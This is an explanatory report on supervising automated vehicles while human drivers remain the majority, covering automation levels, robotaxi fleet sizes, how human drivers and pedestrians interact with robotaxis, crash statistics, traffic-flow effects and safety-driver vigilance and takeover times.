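# Human oversight of automated vehicles while most road users are still human drivers

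## Automated vehicles today and the people who watch over them

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle that can do all of its own driving in at least some conditions. Its automated driving system is the hardware and software that do the driving. Robotaxis, the most visible kind of automated vehicle, carry paying passengers around a city with nobody in the driver's seat. Automated trucks haul freight, and a few private cars can drive themselves on certain roads while their owners look away from the road. All of these operate in what engineers call mixed traffic, sharing the road with human-driven vehicles, which still far outnumber them.

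Driverless operation means running an automated vehicle with nobody on board who is responsible for driving, but it still requires people. Someone responds when a car cannot interpret a street closure, someone drives out to a car that will not move, and a police officer may have to deal with it before anyone from the company arrives. Human oversight covers this work and public bodies' decisions about where and how the vehicles may run.

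Companies removed the driver in stages. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, began large tests in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, in April 2017 with a driver monitoring each vehicle, and opened a paid service in the state in December 2018. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese search company Baidu, also began with supervisors inside its vehicles and launched its first fully driverless ones in July 2022, according to CleanTechnica's *Apollo Go Reaches 20 Million Trips, 190 Million Fully Driverless Kilometers* (2026). In August 2023, a California regulator allowed Waymo and its rival Cruise to charge for rides without a safety driver in San Francisco at any hour.

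### Who must respond when the system cannot cope

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, by how much of the driving task a system takes on. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) summarises the SAE standard's definition of that task as steering and speed control; noticing, recognising and responding to objects and events; planning manoeuvres; and making the vehicle conspicuous where necessary, for instance with its lights or horn. Choosing the route is a strategic decision and is not part of the driving task.

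At Level 0 a person does all of this. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 system does both while the driver watches the road. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole driving task, but at Levels 3 and 4 it does so only within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its developer designed it for. A company can also limit its vehicles to fewer conditions than they were designed for. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026 and let them back at the end of July, as Hubbard reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

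For oversight, the levels of automation differ mainly in who must respond when the system cannot handle a situation. At Level 2, the driver must stay attentive and be ready to respond at every moment, because the system may not detect its own mistake. At Level 3, the driver may stop watching but must take over when the system gives notice. At Level 4, the system itself must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state for when the trip cannot or should not continue. The same is true at Level 5, but the system is not limited to a design domain. Today's driverless robotaxis are Level 4.

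A Level 4 car can drive worse than a Level 2 car with a careful person at the wheel, because the level does not measure skill. The labels in company reports also do not always match the SAE standard. WeRide, a Chinese developer, announced in its third-quarter results, *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), that it had delivered more than 100,000 units of a system it describes as "L2++/L3". SAE does not define an "L2++" level. If the driver must keep watching, the car is at Level 2, however much of the steering it does, and is not an automated vehicle in the sense defined above.

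A car that stops in a traffic lane may have reached a minimal risk condition, even though it causes a problem for the people behind it. At Level 4, nobody has to take over the driving within a second or two, but a person often has to get the car moving again.

### The people around the vehicle

A safety driver is a trained person in the vehicle who watches the system and takes over when needed. A remote assistant sits elsewhere and gives the vehicle information, advice or permission, but does not steer, brake or accelerate it. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time from another location. When a car gets stuck or crashes, the operating company can send a local incident technician to the scene. Emergency responders are the police, fire and ambulance crews who meet automated vehicles in the course of their work, whether or not they have training for it. The road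 authority is the public body that runs the streets, including their signals, lane closures and signs.

"Watching over" describes some of these jobs better than others. A safety driver watches continuously. Waymo's remote assistants instead answer questions the car sends, and the car's own system determines whether to use the answer, as Waymo explained in *Advice, not control* (2026). An emergency responder may never have seen the vehicle before it blocks the street.

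The vocabulary for remote work is unsettled, which makes company statements and laws hard to compare. Shi and colleagues, a group from German research institutes, universities and industry, found that the same term can refer to different tasks and that the same task can have several names. An informal document for a United Nations road-safety forum uses "remote management" to cover remote driving, monitoring and assistance. An earlier academic paper uses the same term for all remote tasks other than driving, including dispatching cars and talking to passengers. SAE avoids the term "teleoperation" because authors use it inconsistently. Its definition of a remote driver includes someone inside the vehicle who is not in the driver's seat and does not use the built-in controls, whereas several other bodies require the remote driver to be outside the vehicle.

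Some remote actions fall between advising a car and driving it. A person at a distance might override the driving system by ordering the car to make a safe stop, sound its horn or switch the system off, all without steering. Shi and colleagues report that some researchers treat this as a separate category called "remote intervention". A company that says it has no remote drivers may therefore still employ people who can stop its cars, and a regulator who wants to know about that power has to ask about it specifically.

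### How small the minority is

Waymo had 3,000 vehicles on 17 February 2026. Each week they drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides, by Waymo's count. Eight months later the fleet had grown to 4,000, as DiMauro reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026).

Two Chinese companies are growing quickly from a smaller base. Pony.ai had 1,975 robotaxis at the end of June, according to 刘 (2026), *透视头部Robotaxi企业二季报*, a Chinese newspaper's review of the sector's second-quarter results. By the end of September it had 2,768, or 40% more, according to Pony AI's results statement, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). WeRide reported more than 2,300 robotaxis at the end of October, about 600 of them in the Middle East. Its total of about 4,100 Level 4 vehicles includes other types; the company also runs driverless buses and street sweepers.

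Baidu's current fleet size is harder to determine. It had over 1,000 driverless vehicles in May 2025, as Monika reported in *Baidu's Apollo Go surpasses 11 million rides* (2025), but that count is now old. Distance driven allows a rough estimate. Apollo Go's vehicles covered about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter of 2026, and the service had reached 30 cities by October, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, a news report on Baidu's results. Some 1,200 vehicles would account for that distance if each drove as far as a Waymo car did in February, and it would take more if each drove less.

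Together, these four companies run more than 10,000 robotaxis, not counting those of Tesla and Amazon's Zoox. Tesla opened its service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car, and began adding unsupervised cars in January 2026.

The automated share, or penetration rate, is the fraction of vehicles on a road or in an area that are automated. The United States has roughly 290 million registered vehicles. Waymo's 3,000 cars in February were about 0.001% of them, and a fleet of 4,000 is about 0.0014%, or one vehicle in 72,000.

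That figure understates how often other road users encounter a robotaxi, because robotaxis work all day while private cars are parked most of the time. Based on Waymo's February numbers, each of its vehicles averaged about 190 miles a day. The average registered American vehicle covers about 30, based on total driving of somewhat over three trillion miles a year. Waymo's share of miles driven was therefore around six times its share of vehicles, but still only about 0.006%.

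National averages also don't show how tightly the vehicles cluster. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) relays Bloomberg's breakdown of Waymo's fleets at the start of September. The table below lists the six largest, and its last column divides the number of vehicles by the service area. These densities are approximate because most of the underlying figures are minimums.

| Metropolitan area | Waymo vehicles | Service area (km²) | Vehicles per km² |
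|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | over 860 | 1.4 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 310 | 2.9 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | over 900 | 0.6 |
| Austin | over 300 | over 390 | 0.8 |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 260 | 0.8 |
| Miami | over 200 | 260 | 0.8 |

San Francisco and Los Angeles together have about half of the company's vehicles. Average densities hide local concentrations, since the San Francisco service area is about seven times the size of the city and the cars cluster where the riders are.

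By a rough estimate, automated vehicles account for 2 to 4% of the miles driven in central San Francisco. Waymo's vehicles drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about 360,000 miles a day, according to the regulator's data that Hubbard analysed. If the San Francisco region's share of those miles matches its share of the two big Californian fleets, its cars drive about 200,000 miles a day. Assuming that half of those miles are inside the city, and that all vehicles together drive between five and ten million miles a day there, the automated share in the city is 1 to 2%. The estimate for the central district assumes that the share there is twice as high.

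The total for city traffic and the split between city and suburbs are assumptions, and either could be off by a factor of two. A roadside count on a few downtown streets would give a better estimate. Still, the estimated automated share of distance driven in the central district is several hundred times the national share. A driver there may see automated vehicles on every trip, while most Americans elsewhere seldom or never see one.

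### How long the minority will last

The companies' published plans cover only the next year or so. Waymo intends to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 and to pay for the expansion partly with $5 billion of new debt, DiMauro reported. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, mentions an interim goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Both goals require much faster growth than the roughly 125 vehicles a month that Waymo added from February to October. Reaching 20,000 on time takes more than 1,100 a month, and reaching 8,000 by New Year would have taken 4,000 new vehicles in ten weeks. Pony.ai's target of 3,500 robotaxis by the end of 2026 is closer to its recent pace. It needed 732 more in the last quarter, after adding 793 in the third.

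The operators have a financial reason to keep growing. 刘 reports that Pony.ai estimates it would need 40,000 to 50,000 robotaxis or more for its free cash flow to turn positive, at least fourteen times as many as it had in September. But riders may not fill such large fleets. In California, Waymo's rides fell 3% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third while its miles rose 18%, and nearly half of those miles had no rider aboard. Hubbard offers several possible reasons, including a fleet that has grown faster than demand, cars moving into position to serve new areas, and the after-effects of the freeway pause. September was still Waymo's busiest month in the state so far. One uneven quarter is weak evidence of a limit on demand, but a forecast that extends the growth in vehicles assumes that ridership will grow too.

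Even if Waymo meets its goal, 20,000 vehicles would be about 0.007% of those registered in the United States. The national fleet also turns over slowly. Americans buy around 16 million new vehicles a year. If all new vehicles were automated from January 2027, and each replaced one driven by a person, human-driven vehicles would remain the majority for about nine years, until around 2036. No carmaker is close to making only automated vehicles, so the real date should be later, probably much later.

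This calculation counts vehicles, but automated vehicles could reach half of all traffic sooner if measured by distance driven. If robotaxis kept driving six times as far as the average vehicle, they would reach that share once they were one in seven vehicles. That would be about 41 million vehicles, two thousand times Waymo's goal for 2027. The shift could also come faster if many households gave up their cars, because that would shrink the human-driven fleet as well as enlarge the automated one.

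The share of automated vehicles will rise sooner in city centres than in the country as a whole. If Waymo reached 20,000 vehicles and San Francisco kept its present portion of the fleet, the share in the city's central district would rise from the estimated 2 to 4% to between 10 and 20% by the end of 2027. The true figure would probably be lower, because Waymo is sending many of its new vehicles to new cities.

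## Why a small share of automated vehicles makes driving harder to supervise

Even if Waymo's growth plans succeed, people will still drive most of the vehicles around its robotaxis. Anyone supervising a robotaxi, from inside it or from a control room, therefore has to anticipate what both the robotaxi and the human drivers around it will do.

### How often automated vehicles meet each other

If automated and human-driven vehicles mix at random and a share p of them is automated, the vehicle ahead of any given automated vehicle is also automated with probability p. In a random pair of neighbouring vehicles, both are automated with probability p², and exactly one is automated with probability 2p(1 − p).

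| Automated share (p) | A given automated vehicle follows another | Both vehicles in a random pair are automated | Exactly one is automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

When 1% of vehicles are automated, 99 of every 100 automated vehicles are following a human driver. Long lines of automated vehicles are also rare. If p is the automated share, the average unbroken run is 1/(1 − p) vehicles long, which is 1.1 at a 10% share and only 2 at 50%.

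Automated vehicles cluster in traffic, because a robotaxi fleet works in a few districts and its cars gather at the same stations, busy streets and charging depots. If automated vehicles make up 2% of a city's traffic, but all of them drive in central districts that carry a quarter of it, their share in those districts is 8%. An automated vehicle then follows another 8% of the time, four times as often as the city-wide average suggests.

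Bunching along a street has a similar effect. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (Lyu, Guo and Roncoli, 2026) describes it with a clustering intensity, O, which is 0 when automated and human-driven vehicles mix randomly and 1 when they are completely separate. If p is the automated share of traffic, the probability that the vehicle behind an automated one is also automated is p + O(1 − p). If p is 3%, about the level estimated for central San Francisco, and O is 0.2, a value chosen here only as an example, that probability is 22% instead of the 3% expected with random mixing.

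Vehicles from the same fleet do meet and occasionally collide. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a crash study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, mentions two minor sideswipes between Cruise vehicles in April and May 2023. But even in the clustered example, nearly four out of five automated vehicles have a human driver ahead of them.

Vehicles that exchange messages could in principle follow each other closely, coordinate who goes first at a junction, and perhaps reduce the number of staff a fleet needs. Each of these benefits requires another vehicle with compatible equipment. In the model used in *Platooning Connected, Autonomous, and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026), a connected automated vehicle reverts to the same following gap as an ordinary automated vehicle whenever the vehicle ahead cannot cooperate. If companies use incompatible systems, the chance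 of encountering a compatible vehicle is lower than p.

Junctions are even more demanding. Suppose 10% of vehicles are automated and they are mixed randomly through traffic. When an automated vehicle meets three others at a four-way stop, all three have human drivers 73% of the time, and all three are automated once in a thousand times. The car's software therefore has to work out the order of departure from how the human drivers behave.

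### Signals meant for people

People at a four-way stop often settle who goes first with a look, a nod, a wave or a slight move forward. *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (2024), which reviews field observations, describes eye contact as a prominent signal of whether someone means to cross or to yield. Pedestrians add nods and hand gestures when there is a misunderstanding. A driverless car has to recognise these signals and has no driver to return them.

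When a self-driving car stops, other road users may not know whether it is yielding to someone, as *Walking with Robots* (2026) notes in discussing earlier video studies. Cyclists probably find it harder than pedestrians to see whether a car has a driver because they move faster and tend to look at the road ahead, according to *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024).

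Riders who took part in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) found robotaxis overly cautious and poor at judging the intentions of pedestrians and other drivers. They also described other vehicles cutting the robotaxis off, and one participant said that drivers in Wuhan, China, do not necessarily yield.

Companies can make their cars more assertive, but this makes them harder to supervise. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, saw a Waymo creep forward at a pedestrian crossing before the person had finished crossing. Waymo says it aims for assertiveness so that its cars blend in and are more predictable. If a car always waited, any forward movement would be a clear warning to a safety driver. When an assertive car creeps forward, the driver has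 a second or so to decide whether it is signalling its intention or has failed to detect the pedestrian.

People who are new to driverless cars treat them differently from other vehicles, which makes their intentions even harder to interpret. Some look at the car for longer out of curiosity, test its reactions or take photographs. In one of the studies that *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* reviews, pedestrians avoided the car. Someone standing in front of it may be waiting to cross, taking a picture or blocking the way on purpose, and a camera image may not show which.

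### How drivers behave around automated vehicles

Several studies have found that people follow automated vehicles more closely than they follow human-driven ones. The usual measure is time headway, the time between one vehicle and the next passing the same point. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) describes an experiment in which drivers felt more comfortable behind Texas A&M University's automated Chevrolet Bolt and kept shorter headways. *Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers* compared recordings from Lyft's automated cars with an older set of traffic recordings. Headways behind the automated cars were shorter on average and varied less.

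It is less certain whether the drivers changed their behaviour. *Beyond behavioural change* argues that other factors could account for some of the shorter headways. In a simulator experiment that illustrates how this can happen, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026, *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*) had 63 people drive in traffic where 20 to 80% of the trucks were automated. As that share rose, the portion of following time that drivers spent at gaps below 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5 to 18.1%.

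The average gap grew longer in this experiment because drivers spent more time following trucks, not because their habits had changed. They kept longer gaps behind trucks at every share, and they spent 48% of their following time behind a truck at the highest share, compared with 8% at the lowest. The road studies found shorter average gaps, but that difference may also reflect which vehicles drivers were following.

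Drivers also appear to take smaller gaps when they cut in front of an automated car than in front of a human-driven one. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) searched 25,906 short road recordings published by Waymo. They found 706 cases of drivers cutting in front of the Waymo and 3,172 of drivers cutting in front of nearby human-driven vehicles. The median gap was 7.58 metres for the Waymo and 9.57 metres for the others. The difference was slightly smaller in cases with similar speeds, at 7.51 against 9.25 metres.

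Those drivers may have been exploiting a car they expected to give way, or they may have judged, correctly, that it would brake smoothly. The shorter gap was also less dangerous than it seems, because the median car cutting in was 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo, so the gap was usually opening. Gaps below five metres were less common in front of the Waymo, at 9.1% against 14.4%. And because a Waymo tends to leave more room ahead of it, drivers may cut in where other cars would leave them no space.

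The argument that pedestrians will exploit automated cars comes from game theory. Stepping out in front of a human driver is risky because the driver may not stop, and this risk holds many people back. If a car always yields, a pedestrian does better by stepping out, whatever the car was about to do. Adam Millard-Ball made this argument in a 2018 paper, which Alhuraish and colleagues cite. The prediction depends on the car always yielding, so companies have one reason to make their cars more assertive.

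Some people obstruct the cars deliberately. In March 2026 the OECD's incident database recorded attacks on occupied Waymos in San Francisco. According to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi AI Leaves Passengers Trapped During Vehicle Attacks in San Francisco* (2026), the cars' cautious programming kept them from driving away. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) reports that one passenger nevertheless felt safer than he would have with a human taxi driver, because the car's cameras were recording everything and he thought a human driver might have panicked and pressed him to hand over his wallet or phone. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes another case, in which an SUV cut off a Waymo and then reversed into it twice. Such incidents may be rare, but a supervisor has to recognise them quickly, because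 waiting for the road to clear is the wrong response to an attack.

How human drivers adapt to automated vehicles over months and years remains largely unknown. In the simulator study *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, more than 90% of participants drove significantly differently among automated vehicles, but they did not all change in the same way. A simulator session cannot show how they would drive after a year of daily encounters.

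Automated vehicles change too, so older recordings may no longer show how they drive. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) compared Waymo's published recordings with separate observations in Phoenix from the same year. When queues moved off at a green light, Waymos following a human driver left noticeably larger headways in the published data than in the Phoenix observations. The Phoenix sample contained only seven such cases, but the difference is a reason to treat the cut-in figures with caution, since they come from the same published data.

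### Who hits whom

Human drivers run into the back of automated vehicles far more often than the reverse. Teoh and colleagues read US reports of crashes involving Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. The table compares the Waymo cars' two-vehicle rear-end crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

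| Two-vehicle rear-end crashes | Waymo, driverless | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit this one from behind, per million miles | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| This vehicle hit the one ahead, per million miles | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Hits from behind as a share of all crashes | 20% | 11% |

Human drivers are hit from behind at the same rate as they hit the car ahead, because each of these crashes has one vehicle in front and one behind. Hits from behind make up about twice as large a share of Waymo's crashes as of human drivers' crashes, but they happened less often per mile to Waymo's cars. Their share is larger because Waymo's rates for most other kinds of crash were even further below the human rates. The Waymo figures are imprecise because they rest on 13 hits from behind and two crashes in which the Waymo struck the car ahead. For hits from behind, the 95% confidence interval runs from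 65% below the human rate to 3% above it.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a similar imbalance across all US operators of driverless vehicles. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle. Excluding the largest operator gave a similar but much less certain estimate.

Company-written crash descriptions can obscure some cases in which the automated vehicle hit the vehicle ahead. Jang had a language model classify crashes from these descriptions. The model identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the recorded contact points showed the automated vehicle as the striker, so Jang based the estimate on the contact points instead. Teoh and colleagues used the written descriptions, but had three people read them.

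The automated vehicles' own driving may contribute to these crashes. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns* (2025) cites an earlier study in which test vehicles were more prone to rear-end crashes in automated mode than when driven manually. Abrupt or unexpected braking may explain the difference.

Other data give this explanation only limited support. Understanding AI's review of Waymo crashes counted 24 hits from behind while the car was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light, where most drivers expect a car to stop, 13 while it was moving and six while it was yielding. Jang found that 52% of automated vehicles in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact, compared with 65% of human-driven ones. Neither set of figures shows how suddenly the cars had stopped.

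In other kinds of crash, the automated vehicle was stationary unusually often. It was stationary in 65% of sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, such as a left turn through oncoming traffic, were consistently under-represented, as were crashes with no second road user.

Reversing crashes can also look over-represented, partly because operators may tow a car that cannot resume automated driving even if the damage is slight. Counting every tow as a sign of a serious crash therefore makes minor bumps look serious. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, the apparent excess disappeared.

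A supervisor can do little about a driver who runs into the back of a robotaxi at a red light, but the operator still has to handle the aftermath. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes, the car was empty, so it had no occupant to exchange details with the other driver or report an injury. If a minor collision disables a sensor, the operator may also have to send a technician.

### Whether a few automated vehicles can smooth traffic

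A more hopeful view is that a small number of automated vehicles makes traffic smoother. In dense traffic, when one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes harder, and the disturbance grows as it travels backwards until cars far behind stop. A vehicle that leaves some room ahead and holds a steady speed can absorb the disturbance.

Field evidence supports this under favourable conditions. *Investigating Levels of Remote Operation* (Parr, Harvey and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Stern and colleagues, among others, for the claim that a share of 5% may be enough. In Stern's 2018 experiment, about twenty cars drove around a single-lane ring, and smoothing the speed of one of them damped the stop-and-go waves. The ring made conditions favourable because every driver was behind the automated car and nobody could overtake it.

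Motorways are less favourable. In November 2022 the CIRCLES research consortium put 100 cars with cruise control designed to smooth traffic into the morning traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Other drivers could move into the gaps these cars left, and the researchers could not observe the same traffic without the test cars. Lyu and colleagues also cite research in which a smoothing strategy performed differently on a ring and on a straight road.

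The controllers in these trials were designed to smooth traffic. A robotaxi is designed to complete a trip safely, and its driving does not necessarily damp traffic waves. According to Lyu and colleagues, studies that report large benefits often assume connected vehicles, very short gaps or controllers designed for stability. Studies of commercial cruise control and automated vehicles on real roads have instead found long gaps, delayed responses and a tendency to amplify disturbances.

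Some simulations also leave out human adaptation. *Traffic Flow Characteristics and Lane Use Strategies for Connected and Automated Vehicle* (2019) assumes that automated vehicles perceive everything perfectly and that human drivers and automated vehicles do not adapt their behaviour to each other, so its results cannot show what happens if people cut in more often.

Other benefits need a much larger share. Joe-Wong (2023), in *How self-driving cars and human-driven cars could share the road*, describes simulations in which automated vehicles sometimes take a longer route to relieve congestion for everyone. Congestion eased when automated vehicles made up 20 to 50% of traffic. This result came from route choice, so it is not evidence about whether a few automated vehicles can reduce a traffic wave on a single road.

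### Whether delay and risk peak at intermediate shares

Lyu and colleagues used driving behaviour measured on real roads to test the effect of the share of automated vehicles. They fitted a standard car-following model to about 10.7 million four-second recordings, covering all four combinations of human-driven and automated vehicles as leader and follower. They then simulated single lanes of traffic at different speeds and shares of automated vehicles.

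| Speed | Flow as the automated share rises | Amplification in the least stable mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | Falls, and is lowest at intermediate shares | Up to about 3.5 times |
| 72 km/h | Rises | Up to about 1.4 times |
| 108 km/h | Rises | Below about 1.05 times |

Amplification here means how much a small speed disturbance grows from the front to the back of a line of 100 vehicles. The figures are 95th percentiles, so only one simulated line in twenty had greater amplification. Amplification was greatest when automated vehicles were numerous and drove next to each other, not at intermediate shares. Traffic flow was lowest at intermediate shares, but only at the lowest speed.

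The low point in flow depends on how vehicles are paired. Average headway is the mean for the four kinds of pair, weighted by how often each occurs. With random mixing, mixed pairs are most common at a 50% share, so flow is lowest at an intermediate share only if the average headway of the two mixed pairs is longer than that of either unmixed pair. This condition held at 36 km/h, where automated vehicles following human drivers kept relatively long headways. At higher speeds they kept shorter headways than human drivers did, and the low point disappeared.

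Invented but plausible numbers show how large the effect might be. Suppose human drivers stay 2 seconds behind any vehicle, while automated vehicles stay 2.8 seconds behind human drivers and 2.2 seconds behind each other. A lane then carries 1,800 vehicles an hour when all are human-driven, 1,636 when all are automated, and a minimum of 1,588 when two thirds are automated. When 3% are automated, it carries about 1,779, a loss of just over 1%. Under these assumptions, the gaps that today's automated fleets leave would barely reduce traffic flow, even in central San Francisco, though a single car blocking a lane could reduce it far more.

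The result depends heavily on the model and its data. Lyu and colleagues simulated one lane without lane changes, so drivers could not cut in. The high-speed recordings of automated vehicles came largely from highways, which may partly explain why these vehicles kept shorter headways at speed. A model with connected vehicles or a different cruise controller could give the opposite result at the same share of automated vehicles.

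Direct evidence on crash risk exists only for traffic with a very small share of automated vehicles, and it does not suggest that risk is rising towards a peak. By Teoh and colleagues' figures, a human-driven vehicle is involved in about 0.87 two-vehicle rear-end crashes per million miles, as either the striking or the struck vehicle, and a driverless Waymo in about 0.30. Replacing some human driving with Waymo's should therefore reduce these crashes from the outset, provided the robotaxis do not cause extra crashes among the vehicles around them. This estimate is based on one company's cars on city streets, where two automated vehicles seldom met.

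## Supervision from inside the vehicle

Before a company runs its vehicles empty, safety drivers have to catch the system's mistakes among pedestrians and human drivers whose intentions are already hard to read. Unlike someone driving an ordinary car, who is always busy, a safety driver may do nothing for hours and then have two seconds to act.

### From watching to taking over

A takeover has five steps. The supervisor watches the road and the car, notices that something is wrong, decides whether to intervene, takes control by steering or braking, and stabilises the car in its lane at a suitable speed.

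Supervisors notice a problem most easily when the car sounds an alert. But in what researchers call a silent failure, the system does not detect a hazard and so cannot warn about it, and the supervisor has to spot the hazard by watching the road.

Deciding whether to intervene takes time because the supervisor has to predict what the car will do as well as what the traffic will do. If a pedestrian steps into the road 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the system will probably brake, and a safety driver who brakes first may interrupt the test unnecessarily. If the driver waits one second to see whether the system brakes, the car travels 14 metres, and it needs another 14 to stop under hard braking. That leaves 12 metres, or less than a second, for the driver to move a foot to the pedal.

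Researchers know less about the last step. Most experiments measure the time until the driver first brakes or steers, but Martens and Zhang (2020) caution in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that this takeover time does not measure the quality of the takeover.

### Why attention declines

People who watch for rare events detect fewer of them as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018), participants monitored the road from a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. As the drive went on, they missed more hazards and reacted more slowly to those they saw. They detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). They also rated the task as demanding and stressful.

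Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019) reports a follow-up by researchers at Rice University and Texas Tech, which found that the ability to react to hazards fell by as much as 21% after 40 minutes. People also tire when they drive manually, so a fair test needs a manual-driving comparison group. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Greenlee's group that included one. Overall, drivers detected hazards about equally well in manual and Level 2 driving, but detection declined more steeply at Level 2. Level 2 drivers also raised more false alarms over time and became worse at telling dangerous events from harmless ones.

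The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that the vigilance decrement occurs largely because laboratory experimenters impose an artificial monitoring task on people. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review, replies that similar failures occur in surveillance and military monitoring. The size of the effect in safety drivers remains uncertain. Simulated hazards arrive far more often than real system failures, which should keep participants more alert, but participants also know that nobody can get hurt, which may make them less alert.

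People also come to trust automated systems that seldom fail, so they monitor them less carefully and are more likely to miss a failure. This is known as automation complacency, and researchers have found it in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial monitoring. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reviewed this research in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

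Suppose, for illustration, that a system needs a takeover once every 10,000 miles, and its safety driver covers 100 miles a shift and works 20 shifts a month. The driver has to take over about once every five months. If engineers make the system ten times more reliable, the interval grows to about four years. The car is then much safer, but the driver gets almost no practice in noticing real failures.

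### How long a takeover takes

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest synthesis of takeover experiments, covering 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time was measured from an alert, or from the start of a critical event, to the driver's first intervention. The 520 average times, each for one group of drivers under one set of conditions, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

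The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers generally took longer when they had more time available, so takeover time partly reflects how soon they choose to act. What they were doing beforehand also mattered:

- Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average.
- A visual task that left the hands free added 0.29 seconds.
- Drivers were a full second faster at their second takeover than at their first.
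- An audible alert cut 1.41 seconds compared with a purely visual one, although five or fewer studies tested this.

These averages don't show the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Times also varied more between drivers in conditions with longer averages. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Drivers received an alert in most conditions, so the figure of 2.72 seconds mostly leaves out the time a supervisor needs to notice a silent failure.

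Company records suggest faster responses. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a 2026 review, calculates an average response time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The manufacturers' own averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. If the drivers were trained testers with their hands near the wheel, they should have responded faster than ordinary participants in a simulator. But the companies may also have started timing at different points.

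A car travels about 13.9 metres a second at 50 km/h and 30.6 at 110 km/h. The table shows how far it goes before the driver acts.

| Time before the driver acts | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1.14 s (company records) | 16 m | 35 m |
| 2.72 s (average across experiments) | 38 m | 83 m |
| 5 s (example of a slow driver) | 69 m | 153 m |
| 10 s | 139 m | 306 m |

A driver who takes 2.72 seconds to respond and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 52 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 150 metres from 110 km/h. Braking accounts for 14 metres of that distance at the lower speed and 67 at the higher.

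A driver who is looking at the road may still respond slowly to a hazard. In a simulator at the University of Leeds, Lee and colleagues had 48 drivers complete two manual drives and two with hands-off Level 2 automation, each lasting about nine minutes. The drivers knew that the automation would not respond to any hazard. Eye trackers showed that they looked at most hazards equally early in both modes, but under automation they began to brake or steer 0.64 to 1.05 seconds later. At the simulated speed of 30 mph, the car travels another 9 to 14 metres in that time.

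In the manual drives, people often slowed before a pedestrian became a danger, but with automation on they tended to wait. Lee and colleagues had told participants to keep the automation engaged as much as possible, which may explain some of the delay. A safety driver testing a system has a similar reason to wait.

### Safety drivers, owners and drivers who receive notice

Because a trained safety driver is at work, the employer can choose the route, ban phones, film the driver and limit the length of a shift. But the system is usually still in development, so the safety driver must expect failures that engineers have not yet seen and that may come without an alert.

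The owner of a Level 2 car also has to watch the road constantly, but without an employer's training, supervision or shift limits. The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to crashes of Level 2 cars in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. Owners also cannot count on a timely alert. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* describes road tests in which two cars signaled the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane.

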